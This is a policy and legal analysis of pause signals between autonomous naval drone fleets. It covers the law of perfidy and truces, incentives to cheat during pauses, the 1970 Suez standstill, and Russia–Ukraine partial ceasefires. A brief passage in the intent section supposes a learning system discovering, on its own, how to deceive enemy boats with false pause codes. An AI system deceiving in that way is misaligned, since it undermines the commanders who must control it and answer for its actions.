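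Ships already use a similar signal. Under the international collision regulations, a ship that can't maneuver as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. A boat that loses contact with its headquarters could switch on a light reserved for that purpose. But a boat with faulty software may not detect the fault, so headquarters must also be able to notify the other side.

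A could abuse these notices by ordering an attack and then claiming that the boat was out of control. B would struggle to disprove this, since outsiders can't readily verify whether a craft is acting autonomously, according to Shugart's CNAS study. One remedy is for the terms of the pause to let B sink any boat that A has declared out of control. A would then risk losing a boat each time it lied. It would still have a reason to declare a boat that really was out of control, because an undeclared one that fired could end the pause for the whole fleet. Horowitz and Scharre think ideal rules work this way, making it against a state's own interests to break them.

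Citing scenario exercises, Shugart cautions that confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. A government that expects war may not want to tell its enemy which boats it can't control.

### What needs engineering and what needs trust

Two navies could signal a stand-down using existing digital signatures, radios, signal lights and hotlines. They would still have to agree on a message format and frequencies, and build software that can recognize the other side's lights in bad weather and distinguish attacks from point defense. They could test all of this in a joint exercise with unarmed boats, without sharing their code.

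They can't test each other's intentions in the same way. Shugart's study suggests building agreements on things the other side can observe, such as a craft's position, movement, lights and broadcasts. The other side can't observe a craft's programmed rules for opening fire. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) warns that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". B's paused boats might likewise need only one radio message to start attacking, and until then they would look exactly like boats that B meant to keep paused.

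Distance can replace some of this trust. Suppose the boats' munitions have a range of 5 kilometers and the terms require the fleets to move 17 kilometers apart. If B's boats can travel at 20 meters a second and A's stay where they are, B's boats need ten minutes to come within range, long enough for A's officers to finish their review. A could see them approaching without knowing anything about their software. If the munitions had a range of 50 kilometers, the fleets would have to move 62 kilometers apart for the same warning, and many straits are too narrow for that.

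## Truce flags, perfidy and machine signals in the law of war

B could offer A a mutual pause, wait until A's boats stopped attacking, and then attack. The law of war has forbidden some tricks of this kind since soldiers carried such offers under a white flag. Lawyers disagree about how far the old rules apply when one computer sends the offer and another accepts it.

### Flags of truce and armistices

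The Hague Regulations of 1907, which govern war on land, protect an envoy who advances under a white flag with authority to talk to the enemy. The enemy may not attack him or the few people with him, such as an interpreter. But the enemy commander doesn't always have to receive him, and may take steps to stop him from gathering information. The Regulations also forbid "improper use" of the flag. Case Matrix Network, an online legal database, reproduces the main articles.

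This protection covers the envoy's party, not the army that sent it. Even if a court treated A's radio broadcast as a modern white flag, it would protect only whatever carried the message and leave A's other boats open to attack. A needs an agreement to protect the whole fleet.

The Regulations call an agreement to suspend fighting an armistice. It may cover the whole war or a single area, and each side must notify its troops officially and in good time. If the armistice has no fixed duration, either side may resume fighting after giving the agreed warning. If one side seriously violates the armistice, the other may cancel it and, in an urgent case, resume fighting immediately.

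A fifteen-minute pause in the strait could fit these rules fairly well. Because it has a fixed end, neither side would have to give further warning before resuming fire. If B launched a salvo after ten minutes, A could fire back at once. The duty to notify is harder to meet, because A can't reach a boat that has lost its radio link. The pause wouldn't need a special treaty. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that enemies may agree to suspend hostilities even for purposes not mentioned in the law of war.

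Customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have joined a treaty, adds two rules. Commanders may contact the enemy by any means, as long as they act in good faith. And a state may not agree to suspend combat when it plans to use the agreement for a surprise attack. The second rule seems the best fit for a false mutual pause, because breaking it requires neither a white flag nor a death. It does require an agreement, which would be much easier to show if both governments had accepted in peacetime that their computers could commit them to a pause.

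### What Additional Protocol I prohibits

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the modern rules on deception and surrender.

| Article | What it prohibits | Bearing on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy | Might cover a false pause that exposes people to attack |
| 38 | Improper use of the red cross, and deliberate misuse of other internationally recognized protective signals, including the flag of truce | Covers a pause signal only if states recognize it internationally |
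| 40 | Ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis | Limits how a force may program weapons that attack people |
| 41 | Attacking people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are defenseless through wounds or sickness | Protects crews, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape |

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. Customary law still prohibits all of these states from killing or injuring by perfidy, though states disagree about its details. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center on cyber defense, explains that the ICRC thinks the customary rule also covers capture and that the United States disagrees. The rule also applies beyond land warfare, and Henderson, den Dulk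 and Lewis examine how it applies to unmanned vessels and aircraft.

### Is a false pause perfidy?

An act can be perfidy only if it invites the enemy to rely on a protection that the law of war provides. A soldier who pretends to surrender does this, because the enemy may not attack someone who has surrendered. A paused warship has no such protection and remains a lawful target after it stops firing.

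If B merely announces, falsely, that its boats are holding fire, A has no legal duty to hold fire in return, so B's lie looks like ordinary misinformation. Under an agreed pause, A does have a duty to stop, but B could argue that this duty comes from the agreement and not from any protection in the law of war. A could answer that the law of armistices is part of the law of war. The Protocol's examples of perfidy include feigning an intent to negotiate under a flag of truce, so A's case would probably be stronger if B's offer had also proposed talks.

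The second difficulty is that Article 37 refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence", but in the strait a computer accepts the offer. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber warfare, records that its experts disagreed about whether a computer's confidence counts. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, describes a case based on one in the manual, in which officials' pacemakers accept malicious software as an update from the manufacturer and then malfunction, killing some of the officials. Most of the experts would call this perfidy, but the others thought that confidence "presupposes human involvement."

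Price agrees with the minority. The definition refers to leading an adversary to *believe* something, and computers have no beliefs. US law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". He also compares software to passwords. A force may lawfully use its enemy's codes and passwords because each side should guard its own, and he thinks each side should guard its computers too.

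Price admits that this leads to odd results. An attacker who kills the patient with the false pacemaker update commits perfidy if the patient approved the update on his phone, because a person was deceived, but not if the pacemaker installed it automatically. An attacker could avoid the rule by first switching off the approval step. Price accepts these results because he thinks the rule exists to preserve trust between people, and an attack that deceives nobody doesn't damage that trust.

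*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, Articles of War, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that a machine has relied on a signal, in the sense that matters for perfidy, if it classifies a target as protected and holds its fire for that reason. Otherwise militaries would face a "compliance paradox", in which following the law more faithfully made their machines easier for an enemy to exploit. Militaries would then have a reason to build machines that ignore protective signals. A similar argument applies to pauses, since A won't keep software that stops its boats if B may freely abuse it.

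Price's reading of the criminal provisions is stronger because they mention persons, though White, Kwik and Velenczei better explain what happens when machines make the decisions. But they define the wrong as imitating a *protected* status, and their main example is a false medical convoy, where a real one would clearly be entitled to protection. Even if courts adopted their view, a false pause would still face the first difficulty, that a real pause may not confer protected status.

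The question about machines also matters less the longer a pause lasts. If B attacks 30 seconds after its offer, it has probably deceived only software. After ten minutes, A's officers will have read the offer and may have kept the fleet paused because of it. Price accepts that the deceived person need not be the victim. In another Tallinn example, a unit e-mails a false promise to surrender and then ambushes the troops who come to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of those troops had heard of the e-mail. A should therefore record when an officer saw B's offer and why he let the pause continue.

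### Intent and harm

B must also have intended to betray the confidence it invited. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect this to be hard to prove, because a state could blame a learning system that discovered the trick by itself. Investigators would probably need access to the system and its design history. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their definition to deception that people planned, and leave open what standard of foresight should apply to deception that nobody planned. Suppose B's software learns in simulation that A's boats stop whenever they receive a certain code. B's commanders might plausibly deny intent after the first attack, but much less so after the second, and by then B could also have copied the trick to a hundred boats in one update.

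Finally, the deception must cause the result that the rule prohibits, which is a person's death, injury or, on the broader view, capture. CCDCOE notes that damage to property alone is not enough. Towing away A's boats wouldn't count as capture, because in legal terms a force "seizes" objects and captures people.

The law is less clear if B's munitions miss a crewed ship. Article 37 doesn't mention attempts. Price reports that the ICRC's commentary includes them, but that the Tallinn experts could not agree on whether they are covered.

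### Decoys, false radio traffic and stolen codes

The Protocol expressly allows ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Cheap drones that trip A's breaker or use up its permissions to fire are decoys, and radio traffic from a fleet that doesn't exist is misinformation. B may use both because neither invites A to respect a legal protection. When A designs its breaker, it must therefore assume that B will use them.

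A forged stop order is probably lawful too. If B imitates A's headquarters and orders A's boats to pause, the boats stop because the order appears to come from their own chain of command. By Price's reasoning, B has used an enemy code, which the law permits. A's protection against this trick is the digital signature on its orders.

The same few bytes of data could therefore have different legal effects depending on what they mean. B would probably be using a lawful ruse if it forged an order to pause from the boats' own headquarters, but it might be acting unlawfully if it offered a mutual pause under the two sides' agreement in bad faith. Navies should use separate formats for the two messages so that an inquiry can establish which one the boats received.

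### Could a machine signal be a flag of truce?

If a pause signal counted as a flag of truce, A would not have to show that anyone died. CCDCOE's *Misuse of established indicators* says the ban on improper use is absolute and the flag may be used only to communicate a wish to negotiate. The US Army field manual that Case Matrix Network quotes also forbids using the flag merely to gain time to retreat or bring in reinforcements. B would therefore break the rule if it paused only to bring up more boats, even if it never fired again.

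The international law scholar Yoram Dinstein thinks the flag still matters because, in his view, negotiations are possible only face to face. Knut Dörmann, who wrote a study of the war crimes that the International Criminal Court can try, thinks the same ideas could cover modern communications with the necessary changes. Case Matrix Network cites both. Dörmann's approach suits the strait better because there is nobody there to carry a flag. Even so, it would be a closer fit for an offer to talk than for the bare message "we have stopped".

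Article 38 offers another route because it also protects other internationally recognized signals, which don't have to be visible. CCDCOE includes the distress signals established by the UN agencies for telecommunications and civil aviation. But a code that only A and B have agreed on is not internationally recognized. The Tallinn experts could not even agree whether an e-mail misuses the red cross if it falsely appears to come from an "@icrc.org" address but doesn't display the emblem.

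Misusing a truce flag isn't always a war crime. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(vii)-1 Flag of truce* lists the elements of the crime at the International Criminal Court, which include using the flag to feign an intention to negotiate and causing death or serious injury. An officer who misused the flag only to sink drones would break the law of war but would not commit this crime. The database lists no international case law on the crime, so designers have no international rulings to guide them.

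### Three cases in the strait

Suppose A and B have agreed in peacetime on a code for mutual pauses and have authorized their computers to accept it.

| Case | Perfidy? | Violation of the law on truces? | Misuse of a flag of truce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sends the code in bad faith and kills sailors on a crewed ship | Arguable | Yes | Only if the code counts as a flag |
| B sends the code in bad faith and destroys only drones | No | Yes | Only if the code counts as a flag |
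| B pauses sincerely but attacks early | Only if B later renewed the pause in bad faith and people died or were hurt | Yes | Probably not |

In the first case, A's boats are escorting a destroyer. B sends the code, the escorts stop attacking, and B sinks the destroyer. B intended the betrayal and sailors died, so whether this was perfidy depends on whether the agreement gave B's fleet a protection under the law of war and whether anyone relied on it. Reliance would be easy to show if the destroyer's captain had seen the offer and held his own fire because of it. But A can show that B acted illegally without proving perfidy, because B agreed to suspend combat in order to make a surprise attack.

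In the second case, B uses the same code to sink 50 uncrewed boats. According to Price, lawyers call bad faith that hurts nobody and misuses no recognized emblem "permissible perfidy". A would have to rely on the rule against sham truces. If sailors died later because the escorts were gone, A might try to link their deaths to the deception. The e-mail example shows that a gap of several days doesn't break the link, but the deception must still be the direct cause of the deaths. This case seems the most likely of the three between two uncrewed fleets, and the law of perfidy helps least in it.

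In the third case, B accepts the pause in good faith at 2 p.m., sees A's reinforcements arriving, and attacks at 2:10. B has violated the armistice, and A may fire back immediately. B hasn't committed perfidy, because it didn't intend to betray A when it accepted. But if the terms required each side to renew the pause every minute, and B sent a renewal at 2:09 after deciding to attack, that renewal would invite A again to rely on the pause. Frequent signed renewals would therefore give A better evidence of B's intent, but they would also add messages that a jammer could block.

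A single shot is harder to classify, because one of B's boats may have missed the order to stop. The Hague Regulations limit the remedy to punishment or compensation when private persons break an armistice on their own initiative, but a navy's boat is not a private person. The Regulations also do not specify whether one stray munition is a "serious" violation, which would allow A to cancel the armistice.

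### Surrendering to drones

Surrender protects people more fully than a pause does. Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* traces this protection to the lack of any military necessity for attacking people who have surrendered. That reasoning doesn't apply to a paused fleet, because it is still armed.

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to drones. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, Articles of War, 2023) describes a Ukrainian program called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier arranges his surrender through a hotline and goes to a meeting point. When a small drone arrives, he faces it with both hands raised. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's defense ministry reported that the program had received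 1.2 million inquiries by early 2023, but had posted video of only one such surrender.

In a more recent case, reported by DroneXL (2026), Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot of Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area of the fighting. The case shows that soldiers will surrender with no enemy soldier present, but it is not evidence that software can recognize a surrender. The "I Want to Live" procedure depends on an operator who watches the video.

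Lawyers disagree about when such a surrender takes effect. Some hold that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, because it can't take prisoners. During the Iraq War, a lawyer gave this advice to the crew of an American Apache helicopter, who then killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer to judge each case by what the aircraft's operator can do. They compare a Ukrainian drone to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners. In their view, a soldier who follows the drone's directions has surrendered, even if the drone is unarmed. Ukraine then owes him food, shelter and medical care, which a small drone can't provide.

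DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides a surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion. An autonomous weapon would have the most difficulty with the attempt. The person surrendering must express his intention clearly, but the signs depend on the setting. On land he puts down his weapon and raises his hands. At sea a crew usually surrenders together by lowering the ship's flag, and an autonomous boat's camera would have to detect the flag's absence through smoke and spray.

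Optimists expect machines to manage this eventually. Price cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's example of an autonomous weapon able to tell civilians from combatants in a city, and adds that fear and fatigue wouldn't affect its judgment. White, Kwik and Velenczei partly accept the related argument that a machine is harder to fool with a staged surrender because it feels no pity. But they think it overlooks the larger weakness, which is that a machine applies its rules so consistently that an enemy can map and exploit them. Price imagines stickers that a weapon reads as a red cross but people can't see. He would cover them by extending the rules on emblems to images meant for machines, rather than by stretching the law of perfidy.

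A's safest course is to keep autonomous attacks away from people. The ladder of permissions already requires a commander's approval before a boat attacks a crewed warship. The commander should also have to watch the ship on video during the attack and be able to call off the boats if the crew surrenders. Missiles can't recognize a surrender after launch either, so this ability can't be a legal requirement for every munition. But a fleet that could keep attacking a crew for an hour, with nobody watching and no means of recognizing surrender, would come close to what Article 40 forbids.

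### What a treaty clause would need to settle

A clause on pause signals should first give the signal a legal effect by requiring both sides to hold their attacks once they have accepted it. Neither side could then argue later that a paused fleet has no protection. The clause should also treat a computer's acceptance as the acceptance of the state that operates it. This would settle the disagreement between Price and the Tallinn majority for pauses, but leave it open for the rest of cyber warfare.

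A rule on pause signals should ban misuse whether or not anyone is hurt. Article 18 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (ICRC) is a good model. It reserves certain signals almost exclusively for medical units and transports, and applies to those signals the rules against misuse of the red cross. A pause signal would need a narrower version that lapsed when the pause ended.

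The negotiators would have to decide which tricks remain lawful. A ban on decoys or on forging an enemy's internal orders would probably fail, because states are unlikely to give these up. States could more easily agree not to send the mutual code just to test how the other side's boats react. The negotiators would also need a rule for stray shots. For example, one munition from a boat that its owner has declared out of control might require only an explanation, while several boats firing together would end the pause.

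Intent is the hardest point to put into a written rule. A clause could make each state responsible for every pause code its systems send, regardless of intent, including any that a learning system sends on its own. Governments may resist such strict responsibility, but the alternative is an inquiry into software that neither navy will show the other. They could reduce the need for such an inquiry by keeping signed records of each offer, acceptance and launch.

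Two governments can adopt such a clause without joining the Protocol, so it could bind the United States. Their agreement would not bind a third state that forged the signal to restart the fighting, and Article 38 would not cover the forgery until many more states had recognized the signal.

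## What an adversary gains by cheating during a pause

If B attacks during a pause, the law may entitle A to fire back or to claim compensation, but A will already have lost the boats. A designer therefore needs to know what B could gain by cheating in the exploitable window, and whether B would later lose more as a result.

### Six ways to exploit a pause

The simplest way to cheat is to move. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 9 kilometers in ten minutes. Suppose fleets A and B stop 14 kilometers apart, and B's boats use a ten-minute pause to close to 5 kilometers. A missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour needs 56 seconds to cross the longer distance but only 20 to cross the shorter one, so B has cut A's warning time by nearly two thirds without firing.

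The same missile flies 150 kilometers in ten minutes. If the pause covers only the boats in the strait, B could launch from a shore battery 150 kilometers away as the pause begins, and the missiles would arrive as it ends. The terms should therefore cover every weapon that could reach the strait before the pause is over.

B can also *resupply*, for instance by reloading boats that have fired all four munitions, or *repair* damaged ones. Ten minutes is probably too short to do much of either, but longer truces have given enough time. The Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, records that the other side used the Christmas and New Year truces of 1966–67 for major resupply efforts. American commanders then argued unsuccessfully against a truce for the Tet holiday. Peace Science Digest lists time to regroup, higher morale and firmer control of territory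 among the benefits of a truce for parties with no interest in peace.

A pause is a good time to gather intelligence, because B can record where A's boats are, which of them obey the order to stop, and how long A's officers take to respond.

An adversary can strike first, either during the pause or as it ends. In January 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam during the Tet truce, when many South Vietnamese soldiers were on leave.

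Finally, B can *provoke a pause* to escape a losing fight. If it has 30 boats left against A's 80, it could fire quickly enough to trip a mutual breaker, and A's fleet would have to stop just as it was winning. B would not need to forge a signal. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues argue in *Costs and Cover* (2022) that parties to civil wars are more likely to accept a ceasefire when the fighting does them more harm. That is often an honest reason to stop, so A could not infer bad faith just because B was losing when the pause began.

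### The Suez standstill of 1970

Several kinds of exploitation occurred together on the Suez Canal. Egypt and Israel agreed to a 90-day ceasefire starting at 10 p.m. GMT on 7 August 1970, according to the CIA, and to a military standstill within 50 kilometers of the canal. By the Israeli account in JTA's *Movement of Missiles Considered Grave Violation of Cease Fire*, the Egyptians moved at least 30 truckloads of anti-aircraft missiles forward in the few hours of darkness before Israeli pilots could see them.

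The build-up continued for weeks. The CIA's briefing for White House budget officials, *BRIEFING (Sanitized), OMB, ON MIDDLE EAST COVERAGE ON 2 OCTOBER 1970, 0930-1100* (1970), puts the number of working Soviet SA-3 missile sites at five just before the ceasefire and probably 27 by the end of September. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger reported 23 equipped missile sites of all types within 25 kilometers of the canal.

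Egypt denied cheating. The agreement allowed "maintenance" of existing installations and "rotation and supply" of the forces already there. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section* shows that Egypt thought this allowed it to move batteries between sites, strengthen weak sites and repair destroyed ones. The United States replied that moving a battery even sideways could give Egypt a military advantage, and asked why else Egypt would want to do it.

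NZPA-Reuter's *Egypt Denies Violation* reports that Egypt in turn accused Israel of rebuilding its fortifications on the opposite bank. The State Department acknowledged that Israel had flown reconnaissance missions over a prohibited area, but regarded the missile movements as a different kind of violation.

The gain was considerable but hard to measure at the time. The State Department thought that the missiles restricted Israeli aircraft but that Egypt still could not sustain an attack across the canal to retake part of Sinai. In October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the canal under the cover of their missiles. An opponent may therefore benefit from a pause years later, in a war that nobody foresaw when the terms were written.

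### When honoring a pause pays

In their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. If A and B expect to meet again, B also has to consider how A will respond to the next offer of a pause.

Let *c* be B's payoff from a pause that both sides honor, and *d* its payoff from cheating once while A complies. If B cheats, A never trusts it again, and B gets only *p* from each later clash. Let *δ* be the weight B gives the next clash relative to the present one, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (equal weight). This weight depends on both B's patience and the chance that there will be a next clash.

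If B always complies, its payoffs add up to *c*/(1 − *δ*). If it cheats now, they add up to *d* + *δp*/(1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good when *c* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*d* + *δp*, which is the same as

*δ* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

Suppose *c* is 3, *p* is 1 and B can gain 5 by moving its boats closer. The required weight is 2/4, or 0.5. If B could instead gain 20 by sinking much of A's fleet, the required weight would rise to 17/19, or about 0.89. For a perfectly patient government, the weight is the chance that each clash will be followed by another. B would need to expect an average of one more clash in the first case and 8.5 more in the second. Two navies that patrol the same strait for decades might meet the higher requirement, but a government planning to settle the dispute this summer would not.

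The condition also assumes that A always notices. If A detects a violation with probability *s*, the required weight becomes

(*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *c* + *s*(*c* − *p*)).

With the smaller gain of 5, detecting only one violation in four raises the required weight from 0.5 to 0.8. A small movement at night can therefore be more tempting than its modest benefit alone would make it.

Refusing all future pauses is also a drastic punishment when a single stray shot could trigger it. If A refused only the next two, B would need a weight of about 0.62 to give up the gain of 5. To deter the gain of 20, A would have to refuse at least nine pauses, and both fleets would go without a pause in each of those clashes.

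Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play a prisoner's dilemma that continued at random and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behavior. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where the theory ruled out lasting cooperation, players cooperated less as they gained experience. Their 2016 survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found cooperation more likely where the theory allowed it.

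But meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that a significant proportion of players always defect even when further rounds are likely enough to sustain cooperation. A should treat the required weight as a minimum, especially since its estimates of *c*, *d* and *p* are guesses about what another government wants.

### Why a decisive first strike defeats the mechanism

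A larger *d* makes compliance harder, but a patient enough B would still comply. A decisive strike also raises *p*, because A can't make later clashes damaging for B without a fleet. Suppose B then controls the strait and gets 4 each time instead of 1. The required weight is 17/16, which is more than 1, so no amount of patience is enough. The same happens whenever *p* is at least as large as *c*, because B then loses nothing when cooperation ends.

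*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies the same weakness in its study of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. States usually hold each other to promises through repeated dealings, but this works only if the other states will still be able to impose consequences. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how they respond.

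Patell and Guest discuss one remedy, a deposit that a state gets back only if it keeps its word. In the strait, a deposit of 15 held by a neutral bank would cut B's gain from 20 to 5 and bring the required weight back to 0.5, provided A could still punish B afterwards. If A couldn't, and *p* was 4, a B with a weight of 0.9 would have to deposit at least 26, more than the attack was worth. Patell and Guest accept that even large deposits may be too small to deter a state that stands to make a decisive gain. They also note that governments have little experience with such arrangements.

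How decisive a first strike might be depends on the forces involved. Shugart argues that in decades of missile warfare at sea, the side that attacks effectively first has had the advantage. He adds that the larger navy almost always wins when technology and training are similar. An effective first salvo can leave an equally large enemy with the smaller fleet. In the earlier example, B's opening salvo left A with 30 boats against B's 100. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model in which every surviving boat keeps sinking enemy boats at the same rate, B would then win with about 95 boats left.

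Shugart thinks these advantages could make a crisis between the United States and China escalate very quickly, even if it began with an accident. He describes the Chinese navy as centered on missiles, and Chinese doctrine as focused on suddenly seizing control of the air and of information before the United States can use its other strengths. Each side has reason to strike first if it believes an attack is coming, and a pause would give each a few minutes to wonder whether the other was preparing one.

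He also sees reasons for restraint. Chinese doctrine values "effective control" in a crisis, which includes avoiding an accidental war. Losing uncrewed craft also provokes less emotion than losing sailors, so governments may find it easier to back down after a clash between machines. An adversary is therefore probably less tempted to cheat when it can reach only uncrewed boats than when it can reach a carrier or a destroyer.

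### Rules that enforce themselves

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre give two examples of rules in the law of war that don't need a court to enforce them, because the enemy's reaction hurts a state that breaks them. An army that fakes surrender teaches the enemy to ignore its soldiers' real surrenders. An army that takes no prisoners gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end.

A pause is somewhat like surrender in this respect. If B uses a pause to attack, A will probably reject B's next offer of one, and B may need that offer accepted when one of its own boats fires by mistake. But surrenders happen in many small encounters, and faking one rarely decides a war. A fleet-wide pause exposes A's whole fleet at once, so B might win the war by attacking during it, even though the attack would destroy A's trust.

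Prize law shows how well such rules can work and how they fail. It began in the 12th century and developed mainly among European states from the 15th to the 19th century. Its rules covered which ships captains could attack, how to identify them, how much force to use, when captains could seize cargo and how to keep crews safe. Horowitz and Scharre find prize law a useful model because captains at sea acted largely on their own, as an autonomous boat would.

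Governments tried to regulate submarines early in the twentieth century, but submarines could follow the rules only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. Governments did not adapt the rules, which gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare during the First World War.

In the compliance condition, the submarine raised *d* and lowered *c*. Once *c* fell below *p*, meaning that following the rules was worth less to a navy than fighting without them, the threat of losing the rules no longer deterred anyone. The same could happen to a pause if the boats that obey it become easy targets. Increasing the penalties for cheating would not solve that problem, so a designer also has to make it reasonably safe to comply.

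### What the remedies leave open

| Remedy | Most useful against | Cheating it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter pauses | Movement, resupply and repair | A sudden strike; tests of how A reacts |
| Continued surveillance | Visible movement | Decoys and concealed repairs; B's own spying |
| Continued self-defense | A sudden strike | Resupply, repair and the arrival of "defensive" weapons |
| Staged or local pauses | A strike on the whole fleet | Moving forces to another area; an attack at the last stage |
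| Outside monitors | A slow build-up | A strike that comes before the monitor reports; hidden changes to software |

*Shorter pauses* mainly limit what B can do during a pause. In one minute, a 30-knot boat covers half a nautical mile and the missile covers 15 kilometers. B would have little chance to reload, repair or escape. Frequent short pauses also bring the next encounter closer, so B has less reason to discount it.

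But A's officers need ten minutes for a review, which would take ten such pauses in a row. The arrangement helps only if A checks B's positions before each renewal and refuses to renew if B's boats have come closer. Otherwise B can move half a mile during each pause and cover the same five miles. A missile launched from 5 kilometers away needs only 20 seconds to arrive, far less than the shortest pause useful to an officer.

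*Continued surveillance* raises the chance of detection, *s*, by making movement harder to hide. B can respond as the Egyptians and their Soviet advisers did in 1970, when, according to the CIA, they built dummy sites, varied the appearance of real ones and put SA-3 equipment at sites designed for another missile. Surveillance also helps B choose targets. The terms could keep reconnaissance drones out of agreed areas while still allowing radar, as the Suez agreement tried to do with aircraft, but A would then see less of B's activity.

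*Continued self-defense* reduces what B can gain by attacking. If A's guns stop 80 of 100 well-aimed munitions, A loses 20 boats instead of 100 and can still punish B. Because this remedy affects both *d* and *p*, it is the most important one for a fleet facing a possible first strike. It also makes compliance safer, which prize law failed to do for submarines.

The exception needs tight limits, though. In October 1970 Egypt's foreign minister told the US secretary of state that his government would add missiles near the canal, and called them defensive. They were defensive in that they shot down aircraft, but they could also protect an advancing army. For the strait, the terms should permit only short-range point defense and bar both sides from bringing in more weapons of any kind.

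*Staged pauses* put fewer boats at risk at a time. Suppose 20 boats on each side stop first. If that cuts B's extra gain from cheating to a fifth, from 17 to 3.4, the required weight falls from 0.89 to about 0.63. A's other 80 boats can still strike back, so *p* stays low. But those boats can also keep the exchange going, and in the doubling exchange the munitions would run out before a second stage began. Staging suits a fight that lasts hours, or one that an automatic breaker has already interrupted.

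At the last stage, the whole fleet is exposed again. A could keep a reserve more than 150 kilometers from B's launchers, farther than the 900 km/h missile can fly during a ten-minute pause. A could then punish B even if B sank every boat in the strait.

*Local pauses*, such as the ceasefire around Oleshky in the Russia–Ukraine war, also leave forces elsewhere free to respond. B could use such a pause to move boats from the quiet area to an active one, or a losing force could retreat into the quiet area. The terms could forbid boats from entering or leaving the quiet area during the pause. An exception for damaged boats would be humane if they carried crews, but for uncrewed boats it would mostly help the losing side.

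Outside monitors are best at catching slow cheating, but only if they start watching when the pause begins. In August 1970 the United States had no photographs taken when the standstill began, so it struggled to prove that missiles had moved afterwards. The Israelis had photographs, but they weren't marked with a date or place, and Time reports that an Israeli colonel asked his audience to take his word for when they were taken. American intelligence did not consider the photographs good enough.

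The CIA drew on this experience when it planned how to monitor another ceasefire. Its *Photographic Capabilities to Monitor Middle East Cease-Fire* (1973) concludes that photography would be of limited use without a baseline and explicit terms that both sides understood the same way. Spy planes could confirm that nothing major had changed but could not warn of rapid changes. The first results would arrive about 50 hours after the decision to fly, 300 times the length of a ten-minute pause. Modern drones and satellites can report much sooner, but an attack from 5 kilometers away would still be over before anyone outside the strait could intervene.

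Monitors also can't tell what a boat's software will do next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. It mainly concerns language models that advise commanders, and the strait's boats run on much simpler rules. But B could still load new rules during a pause without changing anything a monitor could photograph. A monitor in the strait should therefore record positions, launches and deliveries from the first second, and make no claim about what B's boats will do when the pause ends.

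Someone also has to act on what the monitor finds. Kissinger wrote that the hesitant American response to the first missile movements probably signaled to the Soviet Union that Washington would overlook violations, and so encouraged more. He was arguing against a State Department plan, and Nixon called his recommendation "too dogmatic". His reasoning still fits the compliance condition, because B faces no greater penalty for a violation that A detects but ignores than for one that A never saw. A and B should agree beforehand on a response that matches the violation. For example, if B's boats advance, A could be allowed to move its boats forward by the same distance.

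## Partial ceasefires in the Russia–Ukraine drone war

Since March 2025 Russia and Ukraine have stopped parts of their war several times, usually for a few days. These pauses show whether troops obey an order to stop and how an enemy uses the time. They are not a test of whether a pause would work at machine speed, because governments ordered them and people carried them out, including the pilots who steer most of the drones. Most reports of violations come from the two armies, and each has a reason to blame the other.

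### Energy strikes and holiday truces in 2025

On 18 March 2025 Trump and Putin agreed to a moratorium on long-range strikes against energy infrastructure, which the Kremlin limited to 30 days. Wolkov, Mappes and colleagues (2025), in *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, Map and Update, March 18, 2025*, found its exact terms unclear. The two sides may have counted the moratorium from different days. A Ukrainian spokesman said neither side had attacked the other's energy sites since 25 March, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘heavy losses’ in east Ukraine amid shaky limited ceasefire*.

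By April each side was accusing the other of breaking the moratorium. The Irish Times' *Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of breaching energy truce* describes Ukrainian reports of a drone strike on a substation and artillery fire that damaged a power line, and Russian reports of drone attacks and shelling that cut power to more than 1,500 households in Russia's Kursk region. If the moratorium covered only long-range strikes, the artillery fire may not have broken it. Both governments sent their evidence to Washington, but they do not seem to have agreed on who would judge it.

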